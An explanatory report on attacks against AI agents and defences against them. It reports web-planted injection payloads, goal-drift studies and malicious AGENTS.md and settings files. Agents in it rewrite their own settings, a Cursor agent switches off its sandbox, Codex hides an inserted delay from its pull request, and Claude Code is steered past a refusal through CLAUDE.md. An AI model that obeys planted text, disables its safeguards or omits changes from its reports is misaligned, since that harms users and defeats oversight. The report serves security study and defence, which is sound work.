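Researchers wrote the instructions in these experiments. Several teams have also searched the public web for payloads, the security term for text that other people planted for AI systems to read.

Google searched monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for known attack phrases. Its Gemini model then classified the matches, and people reviewed the results. Most of the payloads it found were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or attempts to keep AI systems away from a site. A small number were meant to steal data or delete files, and these were less sophisticated than attacks researchers had already published. Google found 32% more malicious payloads in February 2026 than in November 2025, but it doesn't give the counts, so the increase may be only a few pages.

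Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, confirmed 12,075 payloads on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, or about eight pages in every million. Site operators had placed 80.6% of them on their own sites, often to keep AI systems from using their content. The most common template is an instruction to return random numbers. Adding results from two other search services brought the total to about 15,400, of which 99% were written to override the model's task directly.

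That 99% partly reflects how the researchers searched. Both teams started from familiar phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, which are typical of attempts to replace an objective. A search like this would miss the setup steps in the README study, which contain no such phrases, and would probably miss most attempts at reinterpretation or splitting. The counts show that attempts to replace an objective are present on the web but rare, and they provide very little evidence about subtler attacks.

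Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, describes payloads that the security company Forcepoint found on live websites in April 2026. One is an instruction for an AI agent to send 5,000 dollars through PayPal, with the link and every step specified. Another directs agents to a donation page, and a third is meant to make a coding assistant delete files. Others are closer to jokes, such as a request for a poem about corn. Sewani concludes from the detail in the PayPal instruction that it is a "weaponized payload intended for immediate execution". That is a reasonable guess about the attacker's intention, but he doesn't report that any agent made the payment.

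For the PayPal payload to work, an agent with access to a payment account would have to visit that page. The payload is in an HTML comment, which browsers don't display and many programs remove before passing the text to a model. If the payload did reach the model, the model would have to follow the instruction, and the payment service would have to accept the transaction. Finding the payload confirms only that somebody wrote it and put it where an agent might read it. The payloads alone don't support the claim in *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat* (Freestone, 2026) that such attacks are "now being executed against production AI systems in the wild".

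*Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam advertisement for glasses in which the group found hidden text in December 2025. The text claimed that a compliance team had already validated the advertisement, and was meant to get an AI reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded against an ad-checking agent in use.

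Khodayari and colleagues tested whether models would obey payloads from the web. In 5,200 trials, 13 models summarised affected pages in four formats. With plain text, smaller models obeyed up to 8% of the time. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the format preserved the page's structure, such as whether a line came from a comment. A user will notice random numbers in place of a summary, so the trials don't show how often an agent with payment tools would obey a payload written to go unnoticed.

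The lack of reported victims is also weak evidence that no attack has succeeded, because a company might not know that its agent leaked records while doing its work correctly. The low counts on the web don't show that an invoice agent is safe, since an attacker can email an invoice straight to the mailbox the agent reads instead of waiting for a suitable agent to visit a web page.

### Goal drift

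An agent may also lose its objective gradually, without any single instruction to change it. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) calls this goal drift and defines it as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. The agents in the study managed a simulated stock portfolio. The system prompt set their objective as either maximising profit or minimising carbon emissions, and the available stocks forced a choice between the two.

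In one setting, the agents received emails and news articles favouring the opposite goal, such as a pension fund's complaint about low returns, but no message directly told them to change their goal. In another setting, which tested goal switching, the system prompt told the agents to pursue the opposite goal temporarily and return to their main goal once they had met a stated condition. One version of this setting had no hostile messages.

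The researchers measured drift in two ways:

drift through actions = max(0, φ_b − φ_e)

drift through inaction = max(0, ψ_e − ψ_b)

Here φ is the share of the available budget that the agent invests in stocks serving its assigned goal, and ψ is the share of its final portfolio still in stocks that served the temporary goal. The subscript b marks a baseline run without pressure or goal switching, and e marks the test run. If the agent invests 80% of its budget in the right stocks in the baseline but only 60% in the test, its drift through actions is 0.2. Drift through inaction occurs when the agent buys the right stocks after the switch but doesn't sell the wrong ones.

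All four models tested drifted to some extent. When the prompt simply stated the goal, scores under pressure ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. A prompt stressing that this was the agent's only goal reduced drift significantly in every case. Drift also grew with the length of the temporary phase. The researchers attribute part of this to pattern-matching, in which a model becomes more likely to continue one kind of action as the record of it gets longer. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for over 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

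*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pressure test with newer models. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of them drifted over 30 steps, though GPT-4o-mini, included for comparison, did. The newer models then continued the simulation from a transcript in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the assigned goal. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

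In the longest goal-switching test, only GPT-5.1 reliably recovered within ten steps of taking over. Most of the other models put new money into the right stocks but kept the old holdings, despite instructions to use the whole budget. A separate comparison suggests that unclear instructions cause some of the apparent drift. GPT-5-mini recovered fully from the transcript of the pressure test when a sentence in the prompt made explicit that the budget included stocks already held, but not when the team removed that sentence.

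Menon and colleagues also tested whether models that follow their system prompt over a contradictory user message are less likely to inherit drift, and found little connection. Qwen3-235B usually followed the system prompt when the two conflicted, but still inherited GPT-4o-mini's drift.

The effect was weaker in a second environment, a hospital emergency department where the agent had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Messages and patient deaths pushed the agent towards treating the sickest first, but most models returned to the assigned ordering after taking over from GPT-4o-mini. Many people consider treating the sickest first the right policy, so a drift score measures departure from instructions, whether or not it does harm. The evidence for inherited drift is also narrow, because each environment offered only two opposing goals, the pressure test in the stock simulation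 relied on a transcript from a single run, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Drift with and without an attacker

An agent can drift from its objective without an attacker, as the goal-switching setting without hostile messages shows. It may continue an old pattern, lose track of when a temporary goal ends, or misread its instructions. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) also treats misread instructions separately from prompt injection, giving the example of an agent that deletes active files because they match the word "old". The result resembles an attacker's reinterpretation of the objective, even though no attacker was involved.

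The pressure setting is closer to something an attacker could arrange. Anyone who can email the invoice agent can send it weeks of complaints about late payments and warnings that suppliers will stop deliveries. These messages need not contain any instructions, so a filter for planted instructions would have nothing to block. The agent might gradually come to treat fast payment as its objective and stop checking invoices carefully. The newer models resisted pressure in the stock simulation, which suggests that such an attack would be difficult if the agent's history started out clean.

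An attacker who could write to the agent's stored history might exploit inherited drift by inserting a record of earlier sessions in which the agent had paid doubtful invoices without asking anyone. The attacker might also target a cheaper model that handles routine work before passing the transcript to a stronger one. Menon and colleagues did not test either attack. Their transcripts contained real actions by a weaker model, and a forged history might be more or less persuasive. But their results show that a model's resistance to hostile messages can fail when the history it receives already contains the wrong behaviour.

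A company can look for the cause of drift by running the agent again from a clean history with the same request, once with the outside messages and once without them. If the agent drifts only with the messages, that suggests whoever sent them caused it. If it drifts in both runs, the cause is more likely to be unclear instructions or the length of the task. If it drifts in neither, the company should examine the stored history. The company would have to repeat each run several times, since Menon and colleagues found large differences between runs of the same model. Starting a new session every Friday gives drift less time to accumulate, but it doesn't help if the agent loads its old notes each time.

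### When following outside text is the task

In the attacks so far, outside text has pulled the agent away from what the user asked for. The attack and the task are harder to tell apart when the user asks the agent to follow outside text, such as a recipe or a set of installation steps. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) includes tests of this kind. In one, the user asks an agent to open a software project and follow its README step by step. The README tells the agent to run a setup script, which installs the required software along with a scheduled program that gives an attacker remote access. The attack succeeds if the agent runs the script without reading its code. An agent that ignored all instructions in the README would be safe, but it would fail to do what the user asked.

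Kao and colleagues call this the "Trusted Executor Dilemma". Whether the harmful step counts as prompt injection depends on how much authority the user gave the document. If the user authorised every step, the agent has only done as it was told. But hardly anyone who says "follow the README" means to approve the theft of their files, so it is more sensible to assume the user authorised the steps that serve the installation. The agent then has to work out what each step is for, which an attacker can disguise. In this test, for example, the remote-access program is labelled as a health monitor.

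Another approach is to assume that the user lets the agent choose the method but doesn't give it access to anything the task doesn't need. Installing a program rarely requires the company's payroll files, and someone can rule out access to them before the agent opens the README. But unfamiliar software sometimes has unusual, legitimate requirements, and a strict access list would block those too. Kao and colleagues recommend treating documentation as partially trusted and checking each action in proportion to its sensitivity. This is more flexible, but the agent or its software still has to recognise which actions are sensitive. Uploading a configuration file, for example, may be routine in one project and expose passwords in another.

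The same question arises if the clerk tells the invoice agent to follow the payment instructions on each invoice. A supplier can reasonably choose the payment reference and the due date. The clerk can safely delegate the rest of the payment details as long as the supplier register limits which bank accounts the agent may pay.

A person following a malicious README by hand might make the same mistake. The 15 reviewers noticed nothing, which lends this some support, although nobody had asked them to carry out the steps. But the harm can sometimes be prevented even if nobody notices the attack. When Kao and colleagues gave an altered README to OpenDevin, another coding agent, it found the private file and issued the correct command to send it out. The file never left because the agent's isolated environment blocked outgoing traffic.

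## Altered constraints

The company can impose the 5,000-euro limit on its invoice agent by writing it into the rule file that the model reads at the start of each session, or by setting the payment software to refuse larger transfers. Both methods stop the same payments in normal operation, but an attacker has to remove the limit differently in each case.

### Limits in text and limits in code

A limit written as a sentence works only as long as the model follows it. An attacker can get around the limit without editing it by giving the model a reason to ignore it, such as a line in an invoice claiming that a manager has already approved the amount. An attacker who can write to the rule file can also delete or replace the sentence.

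If payment software enforces the limit, it applies a test to every transfer:

the transfer goes through if and only if x ≤ L or m = 1

Here x is the amount, L is the limit in the software's settings, and m is 1 if a manager has recorded an approval. The test does not use the text of the invoice, so the attacker has to raise L, forge the approval, switch off the test, or move the money without using the software.

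Most of the published cases concern coding agents, which have limits of both kinds. OpenAI's system card for the original version of its coding agent, Codex, describes a container (an isolated environment for running programs) that has no network access while the model is in control, and no text in a file can restore the connection. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points in a session. A developer can use a hook to block changes to sensitive folders. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) contrasts hooks with relying on the model to choose when to do something.

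Models also refuse some requests because of their training, but such a refusal is closer to a limit written in text, since it depends on how the model interprets its context. ETN, a Finnish electronics magazine, recounts a case from a 2026 report by the security company Check Point, in which one operator broke into the systems of nine Mexican government agencies. Claude at first refused to help. The operator then added instructions for penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) to CLAUDE.md, a file that Claude Code reads at startup. Claude Code adopted them in every later session, and over 34 sessions the operator's 1,088 prompts led to 5,317 commands. Nobody had hijacked the agent, since the operator was its own user, but the case shows that text saved once can keep overriding a limit in later sessions.

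### Why the agent still looks normal

An altered constraint leaves the objective unchanged, so the agent's behaviour changes only when a newly available action serves that objective better than the old ones. If someone raises the payment limit to 50,000 euros in a week when every approved invoice is below 5,000, the agent makes the same payments and writes the same report as it would have under the old limit. A clerk who compares the payments with the invoices will find no error.

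If an invoice for 12,000 euros arrives while the manager is on holiday, the agent now pays it, whereas before it would have held the payment and told the clerk. The clerk may regard this as good service. A dishonest supplier who inflates an invoice to 40,000 euros also no longer has to get it past a manager. The company can detect the change by inspecting the setting, or by submitting a test payment of 5,001 euros and seeing whether the software refuses it.

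### The instruction file in the Downloads folder

In October 2026, the security company Forever Security described in *Markdown Is the New Executable* an attack in which a text file led a coding agent to change its own settings. The company found the file, called AGENTS.md, in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. Developers use files with this name to give coding agents instructions about a project, and Codex reads them at startup. This one resembled ordinary engineering guidelines but included instructions to install a known malicious package. Forever's software blocked the installation before any code ran. Nobody could establish how the file had ended up in the folder.

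A website could have put the file in the Downloads folder. David (2026) reports in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that the news site BleepingComputer tried Forever's demonstration page in several browsers. Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking, though they displayed a notification. Brave asked first. Operating systems require the user's approval before they run a downloaded program, but a text file doesn't trigger that check. The attack still works only if someone starts an agent in the Downloads folder. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, Codex must also trust the folder, which it does once the user has worked there.

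When Forever ran the attacker's file in an isolated virtual machine, Codex first changed its own settings to register a supposed tool server, a program that supplies tools to the agent. Starting this server installed the package. Because the settings apply to the whole computer, every later Codex session would run the attacker's command, whichever folder the user opened. The file also contained an instruction to open a second Codex session without approval prompts or the sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach.

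Forever reports that the malware ran in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and the team ran the real package only once. Codex refused a short request to install the package, so the length and dull tone of the planted document probably helped the attack succeed.

For Claude Code, the researchers wrote a different file, which presented a new address in the settings as a company's internal gateway. The change sent the agent's requests to a server the researchers controlled. Claude Code normally asks a person to approve such a change and often refuses suspicious ones, but in Forever's tests it went ahead about 50% of the time. Each request carried the user's login token, which the researchers used to take over the account. In about a fifth of tests, they also ran code within the same session, through a helper agent that connected to their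 server immediately.

The two success rates don't measure how much safer one agent is than the other, because the files and the requested changes were different. KIberblick, a German site about AI, points out that Forever sells monitoring for AI agents and that nobody has independently checked its figures. Forever is also inconsistent about how many companies are exposed. It says in one part of its report that about half of its customers run a coding agent inside the Downloads folder, and in another that half have employees who use such agents at all.

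The damage to the customer might have been limited even without Forever's intervention. According to David, the campaign behind the package delivers malware to Windows computers, but the planted file relied on a program that launches jobs on Macs. The case is good evidence that somebody is writing such files and that Codex will follow one in a laboratory, but weaker evidence of what the attacker would have gained.

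Forever argues that there is "nothing here for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch", because an agent that follows the AGENTS.md in its folder is working as designed. This is a reasonable defence of letting the agent read the file, but a much less convincing one of letting it rewrite the settings that limit it just after reading an unknown file. A developer could still let the agent read the file but require a person to change the settings. This safeguard may be becoming more necessary. KIberblick reports that since September Claude Code has also read AGENTS.md when a folder has no CLAUDE.md, so one planted file could now reach both agents.

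### When an agent can edit its own settings

NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* explains that coding agents usually act with the same permissions as the signed-in user. An agent can therefore edit any settings file that the user can edit, including its own, unless something specifically prevents it. The attacker's text has to cause such an edit only once. The program that enforces the limits loads the new settings the next time it starts, and grants the wider permissions without further input from the model. Installing a more resistant model, starting from a clean context or deleting the file that contained the attacker's text would not restore the old limits.

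The effect on the invoice agent can be large even if the attack rarely works. Suppose an attacker sends one doctored invoice a week, each with an independent 2% chance of getting the agent to ignore its spending limit. If the limit is a sentence that the agent can't edit, and every session starts clean, the company should expect about one bad week a year. Now suppose the limit is in the payment software, but the agent can edit the software's settings, and each invoice has the same 2% chance of getting it to raise L. If nobody notices, the probability that the limit has gone by week n is

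1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.02, this reaches 65% after 52 weeks. Summing the weekly probabilities gives an average of about 20 weeks in the year without a working limit. Real attempts would not be independent, and someone might notice sooner. But the calculation shows that a limit in code can protect the company less than a limit written as a sentence if the agent can edit the code's settings but not the sentence.

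*IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026) tested whether malicious bug reports can manipulate coding agents, with AGENTS.md among the targets. The title of a summary of the study gives a success rate of 79%. The 696 test cases all derive from six bug reports in two software projects, so the evidence is narrower than it may appear. Unlike a changed permission, a changed AGENTS.md affects a later session only if the model follows the new instructions in that session.

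An agent may remove a limit without being asked. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes a test by Forever on the coding tool Cursor. A web page hid a command for the agent behind a harmless-looking button, and the user approved the command with a single key press. When Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. The attack didn't work every time, and Cursor fixed the flaw three weeks after Forever reported it.

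One might expect a retry from an agent trying to finish a task that its user appeared to have approved. Code enforced the sandbox, but the model could turn it off, so the restriction lasted only as long as the model left it on. Forever says it has seen similar behaviour elsewhere but gives no rate, so it is unclear how common this is.

### Check Point's findings in project settings

An attacker who can edit an agent's settings doesn't have to manipulate the model. Donenfeld and Vanunu of Check Point examined a settings file that Claude Code loads from a project's folder. The file lets a team share its configuration, but anyone who can contribute to the project can also change the file. They found three flaws, all of which Anthropic fixed before they published their findings.

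| What they changed | What followed | Anthropic's fix |
|---|---|---|
| A hook set to run at startup | After the user agreed to trust the folder, a command ran without the approval that Claude Code requests for ordinary commands | A clearer warning, 36 days after the report |
| Automatic approval of the project's tool servers | A command ran before the user could read the trust prompt | Servers wait for the user's approval, 19 days after the report |
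| The address to which Claude Code sends its requests | The user's API key went to another server before the user had decided whether to trust the folder | No requests until the user agrees, 61 days after the report |

The Hacker News (2026) lists a severity score of 8.7 out of 10 for each of the two flaws that allowed commands to run. The stolen key could do damage beyond one computer because it also gave access to files that a whole team stored with Anthropic. The service blocked downloads of uploaded files, but Donenfeld and Vanunu got around this by having Claude produce an identical copy, which they could download.

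Hooks can also enforce constraints. If the company used one to check the invoice agent's transfers, anyone who controlled the settings file could remove the check or add their own command. Reviewers may overlook such a change because they regard settings as background information about a project. Criminals already exploit similar files. Google Cloud describes a malicious one for a code editor, presented as part of a coding challenge. Security scanners failed to detect it for several days, and Google's analysts linked it to a group of attackers they were already tracking.

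Anthropic's fixes stop a project's settings from taking effect before the user answers the trust prompt, but they don't make those settings safe if the user accepts. Anthropic and Microsoft later relied on the same prompt when they declined Forever's reports about the browsers built into their coding tools. Gal Weizman, one of Forever's researchers, told Help Net Security that an untrusted project is unusable in these tools, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'".

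The trust prompt gives some protection, contrary to Weizman's view, because a cautious developer can decline to open a stranger's project. But a user may trust a folder without having read its settings. In the Downloads case, the user may have trusted the folder months before the malicious file arrived. The Hacker News (2026) also describes an attack through an ordinary README that produced no trust warning, although Anthropic had released three patches for attacks through configuration files in the preceding six months.

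### NVIDIA's Codex finding and OpenAI's reply

In *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, NVIDIA's security testers wrote a malicious software library, included it in a small program that printed a greeting, and asked Codex to change the greeting. When Codex built the program, the library detected that it was running inside Codex and created an AGENTS.md file. Codex followed the instructions in the new file and inserted a five-minute delay into the program.

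Codex also did not mention the delay in its pull request, the proposal that other developers review before a change joins the main code. A comment in the code led the model that summarises pull requests to omit it too. The planted file thus removed the constraint that an agent reports what it has changed, which developers normally take for granted. The file also altered the objective by instructing the agent to ignore the developer's request, and the finished program that NVIDIA published still contains the old greeting.

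The testers had switched off the agent's internet access, but this enforced limit didn't prevent the attack. According to OpenAI's system card, the container has network access during setup, when it downloads the libraries a project needs, so the malicious library could arrive before the restriction began.

NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI in July 2025. OpenAI asked how much risk it added beyond that of an ordinary compromised library, and whether reviewers would see the inserted delay in the list of changes. NVIDIA replied that manual review has limits and that an AI-assisted attack can adapt to its surroundings. In August, OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly increase the risk beyond what compromised libraries and inference APIs (services through which programs can send requests to language models) already allow, and it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this "a fair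 assessment" but maintains that agents add a new dimension to the risk.

OpenAI's argument is strong for the delay. The library's code runs whenever the program calls it, so the attacker could have put a five-minute pause in the library itself. The library could also have edited the program's source code directly, since it could write files in the same container.

The comparison with inference APIs is less persuasive. OpenAI presumably meant that malicious code could call a language model to adapt to an unfamiliar project. With internet access off, the library could not have reached one while Codex was working, but Codex was itself a capable model already inside the container. Codex also provided a way out of the container, through a pull request with a misleading summary from a tool that the reviewers trusted. A reviewer who read every changed line would still have seen the delay, so the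 additional risk depends on how carefully people check an agent's work.

### What a configuration attack adds

OpenAI responded differently to another report it received in August 2025. Check Point had found a flaw in the command-line version of Codex that let a single commit to a shared project run commands on the computers of people who used Codex with that project. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI released a fix in less than two weeks. The two responses are consistent given the access each attacker started with. NVIDIA's attacker was already running code in the place where Codex worked, whereas Check Point's attacker only needed to get a file into a project.

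A configuration attack therefore gives an attacker the most new capability when they can write a file but can't yet run code or use the agent's permissions. The Downloads case fits, because the operating system would have blocked a downloaded program but not a text file. The flaws that Donenfeld and Vanunu found also fit, although the attacker's gain depends partly on what the developer intended to do. The flaws created a new risk for developers who opened a project only to read it, but those about to build and run it would have executed the attacker's code anyway, though perhaps in a more restricted environment.

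Likewise, an intruder who already controls the invoice agent's bank connection gains little from raising L, since they can send transfers without the agent. An employee who can edit the shared settings but can't make payments gains the power to release large sums. A supplier who can only send email gains even more if an invoice can get the agent to raise L.

The comparison should also cover how long the access lasts. The company may discover the intruder and close the bank connection within a day, but unless it also checks L, the agent will go on approving payments that the old limit would have stopped. Those payments will appear in the accounts as ordinary work.

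## Altered priorities, and training models to rank instructions

An attacker can change the invoice agent's behaviour without altering the wording of its objective or constraints, by changing which instruction, source or consideration takes priority when two conflict. The agent still pays approved invoices, within the limit and to registered accounts. Developers have mostly responded by training models to rank instructions, which covers only some of these conflicts.

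### Three orderings

An agent needs separate rankings for whose instructions take precedence, which sources to trust, and which criteria matter most in a choice.

Suppose the clerk tells the agent to hold all payments to a supplier because of a disputed delivery. That supplier's next invoice, for 3,000 euros, contains an instruction to release the money today. If the agent obeys, it ranks the supplier's instruction above the clerk's, although the payment breaks neither of the company's two constraints.

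How an agent ranks its sources matters when documents disagree about a fact. For example, a purchase order gives a price of 2,400 euros and the invoice gives 4,200. The agent normally trusts the purchase order because the company wrote it, but a sentence on the invoice says the purchase order contained an error, and the agent pays 4,200. That sentence makes a claim rather than giving an instruction, so a model that ignored every instruction in an invoice might still believe it.

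An agent's criteria matter when it has to choose, such as in a week when the company's bank balance can't cover every approved invoice. The company wants the agent to start with the invoices where a delay would cost the most. One supplier fills its invoice with warnings about urgency, and the agent moves that invoice to the front. The company owes the money anyway, so the payment doesn't look unusual in the accounts.

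Ordinary testing won't reveal any of these changes. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes instruction following (whether a model satisfies a given instruction) from instruction hierarchy (which instruction prevails when sources of different rank conflict). A company that tests its agent on routine invoices measures only instruction following. A model may also rank instructions differently from the way its developer intended. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites earlier research in which models responded more to social cues of authority than to the intended hierarchy, so an instruction that appears to come from the finance director might carry weight even inside a supplier's invoice.

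### Tool descriptions written to win selection

Agents often choose between tools that do similar jobs. Suppose the invoice agent can convert currency through any of several outside services, connected by the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools. The model chooses by reading each service's name and description, which the provider wrote.

In *A2M*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes descriptions for a malicious tool and keeps those that tend to make agents select it. They tested it on a benchmark with 95 tasks and 527 other tools. When they optimised and tested the descriptions on GLM-4.6, the agent called the malicious tool in 93.6% of cases on average. The same descriptions worked 63.6% of the time on four other models.

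After the agent selects the tool, the tool's output must still lead it to do harm, such as leaking data. The whole attack succeeded on average 74.4% of the time on GLM-4.6 and 24.5% on the other models. The tool descriptions thus kept about two-thirds of their effect on these unfamiliar models, while the full attacks kept only about a third. The selection figures are also more reliable, because tool calls can be checked in a log, whereas a language model judged whether each full attack had succeeded.

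Honest providers also write descriptions to attract customers, so there is no sharp line between advertising and attack. A flattering description may contain no false statements or instructions, and the only harm may be a higher fee. The company can avoid the problem by specifying the conversion service in code, but developers can't choose every tool in advance for an agent with open-ended tasks.

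### Judgement manipulation

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, use "judgment manipulation" for adversarial text that biases an agent's decision without issuing a command. A paper submitted to an AI reviewer might claim that leading experts admire it, for example, or a product review might be written to make a shopping agent misjudge quality. They define the property that such text violates as

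J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

Here q is the user's request, d is the outside material the agent has to read, and J is the agent's decision. δ is any insertion that would not change a correct reasoner's answer. In the week when money is short, J is the order in which the invoice agent pays the invoices, and δ is the supplier's warnings. The order should be the same with or without the warnings.

A company could test for this by deleting the passage and running the agent again. However, a model that samples its output may give different answers to identical inputs, so the company has to compare averages over many runs. Someone also has to know which insertions are irrelevant. A threat to stop deliveries should affect the order only if it is genuine, and the agent can't tell whether it is by reading it. The clerk often can't tell either, although a benchmark designer can decide in advance whether the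 threat is a bluff.

Qu and colleagues consider judgement harder to protect than tool calls. A program can stop an outsider's text from choosing the agent's tools, but not from reaching its judgement, because that text is the evidence the agent must use to decide. Even an agent with a plan that no outsider could alter might still pay the most insistent supplier first. They answer the objection that the property is too vague to be useful by saying that defining it at least exposes a gap in existing defences.

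### Marking untrusted text

Several defences aim to make the model itself treat outside text as material to work on. The least intrusive is spotlighting, which changes only the input. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions. Delimiting places symbols before and after the outside text, datamarking puts a special character between its words, and encoding converts it into a format such as base64, which the model must decode as it reads. In each version, the system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to obey the marked text.

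The Microsoft team tested these methods on 1,000 documents, each containing an instruction to abandon the task and reply with a keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents, delimiting roughly halved the attack's success rate. Datamarking lowered it from about 50% to 3.1%, and encoding lowered it to zero. Hines and colleagues advise against delimiting because more effective methods are also easy to implement, and because an attacker who learns the system prompt could get around it by inserting their own delimiters. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo worse at ordinary tasks but had little effect on GPT-4. It also occasionally caused decoding mistakes, which would matter more in an invoice amount than in a summary. Both models date from 2023 and the attack is simple, so the results are better evidence that marking can work than of how well it works today.

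Google's Gemini team inserted a marker after every eight characters of an email. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), this worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger injections, and would probably fail in some languages. Hines and colleagues had instead explained spotlighting as a continuous signal of the text's source. If Google's explanation is right, marking gives less protection against an attack that avoids the usual trigger phrases, such as an ordinary-looking setup step in a README. But the finding may not apply to datamarking, which leaves words whole, because Google's markers split them.

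### Separate channels and preference training

Early payphones sent voices and commands over the same line, so a caller could make free calls by playing the exchange's control tone into the handset. Telephone engineers fixed this by sending voices and commands over separate channels. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to language models by changing both the input and the training.

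A program called the front end takes the developer's instructions and the outside data as two separate inputs. It joins them with reserved marker tokens and removes anything in the data that could imitate those markers. The team fine-tuned models on a mix of ordinary examples and examples whose data contained an extra instruction that the correct response ignored. The front end stops whoever supplies the data from forging a marker, but the model still receives one sequence of tokens, so whether it obeys an instruction in the data section depends on its training.

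In the tests, every handwritten attack succeeded less than 2% of the time. But an automated search that uses the model's gradients to refine an attack succeeded 58% of the time on a Llama model, down from 97% without the defence. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) notes that StruQ requires modifying the interface and retraining the model. A company that rents a closed model can't do either.

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, blame StruQ's weakness on its training objective, which raises the probability of the right response without directly lowering that of the wrong one. A model can produce so many different responses that favouring one barely affects another. SecAlign therefore trains on pairs of responses to the same injected input x. The desired response, y_w, answers the developer's instruction, and the undesired one, y_l, obeys the injected instruction. Nobody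 has to label these by hand, because a program can paste the instruction from one ordinary training example into the data of another and reuse both known answers. The loss that training minimises is

L = −log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, and π_ref is the probability from a frozen copy of the original model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a scaling factor. The loss falls as the desired response becomes more likely, or the undesired one less likely, relative to the frozen copy. The comparison with the copy also discourages large changes from the model's original behaviour.

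The highest success rates among the optimised attacks were as follows.

| Model | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% |

SecAlign achieved this without lowering either model's score for general usefulness. However, the attacks were designed to make the model print a fixed word, and the standard test counted an attack as successful only if the response began with that word. A model that answered the user and then obeyed the injection would have passed. The results are therefore better evidence about attacks that replace an objective than about those that add one, which are harder for the clerk to notice.

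*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) adapts the recipe to agents by changing the training data in two ways. It varies where the injected instruction appears, which presumably stops the model from just learning to distrust the end of a document. It also uses the original model's own answers as training responses, so the model changes less in ways unrelated to security. The defended model needs no extra computation when in use.

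### The instruction hierarchy

StruQ and SecAlign separate instructions from data but don't rank one instruction above another, so they can't settle a conflict between the company's rules and the clerk's request. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model to rank instructions, with system messages highest, followed by user messages, the model's own outputs and then tool outputs.

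The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is aligned with the higher-ranked ones, and otherwise ignore it or refuse. For example, the clerk's request to pay the oldest invoices first is aligned with the company's rules, but a request to disregard the spending limit is not. To create aligned examples, the team split a request into parts, placed the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to respond as if it had received the whole request at once. For misaligned examples, they trained the model to respond as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction.

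Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo in this way improved its robustness by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training. Describing the hierarchy in a system prompt helped much less. The trained model refused more harmless requests in two tests where those requests were written to resemble attacks. Wallace and colleagues expected it to remain vulnerable to powerful adversarial attacks.

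They simplified the scheme for web pages and tool outputs by treating every instruction there as misaligned. That suits invoices, which rarely need to direct the agent, but it would stop an agent from following installation steps that its user asked it to follow. The hierarchy also ranks only instructions, so it does not determine which of two prices to believe or which supplier to pay first. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) notes that this family of defences protects the prompt, the instruction channel or the ranking within the current request, but does not include a lasting model of what someone deployed the agent to do.

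### Later training methods

Much of the work in 2025 and 2026 changes how researchers produce and score training examples. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trains models to reason about how system and user instructions relate before answering, and rewards answers that a program can verify. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) pairs conflicting text-processing tasks and runs each as a Python program, which gives an exact right answer and an exact wrong one.

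*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and builds the severity of a violation into the training loss, on the idea that overriding a platform's safety rule is worse than overriding a lower-ranked instruction. An average success rate doesn't show that difference, because it counts a failure the same whether the invoice agent ignores a formatting request or its spending limit.

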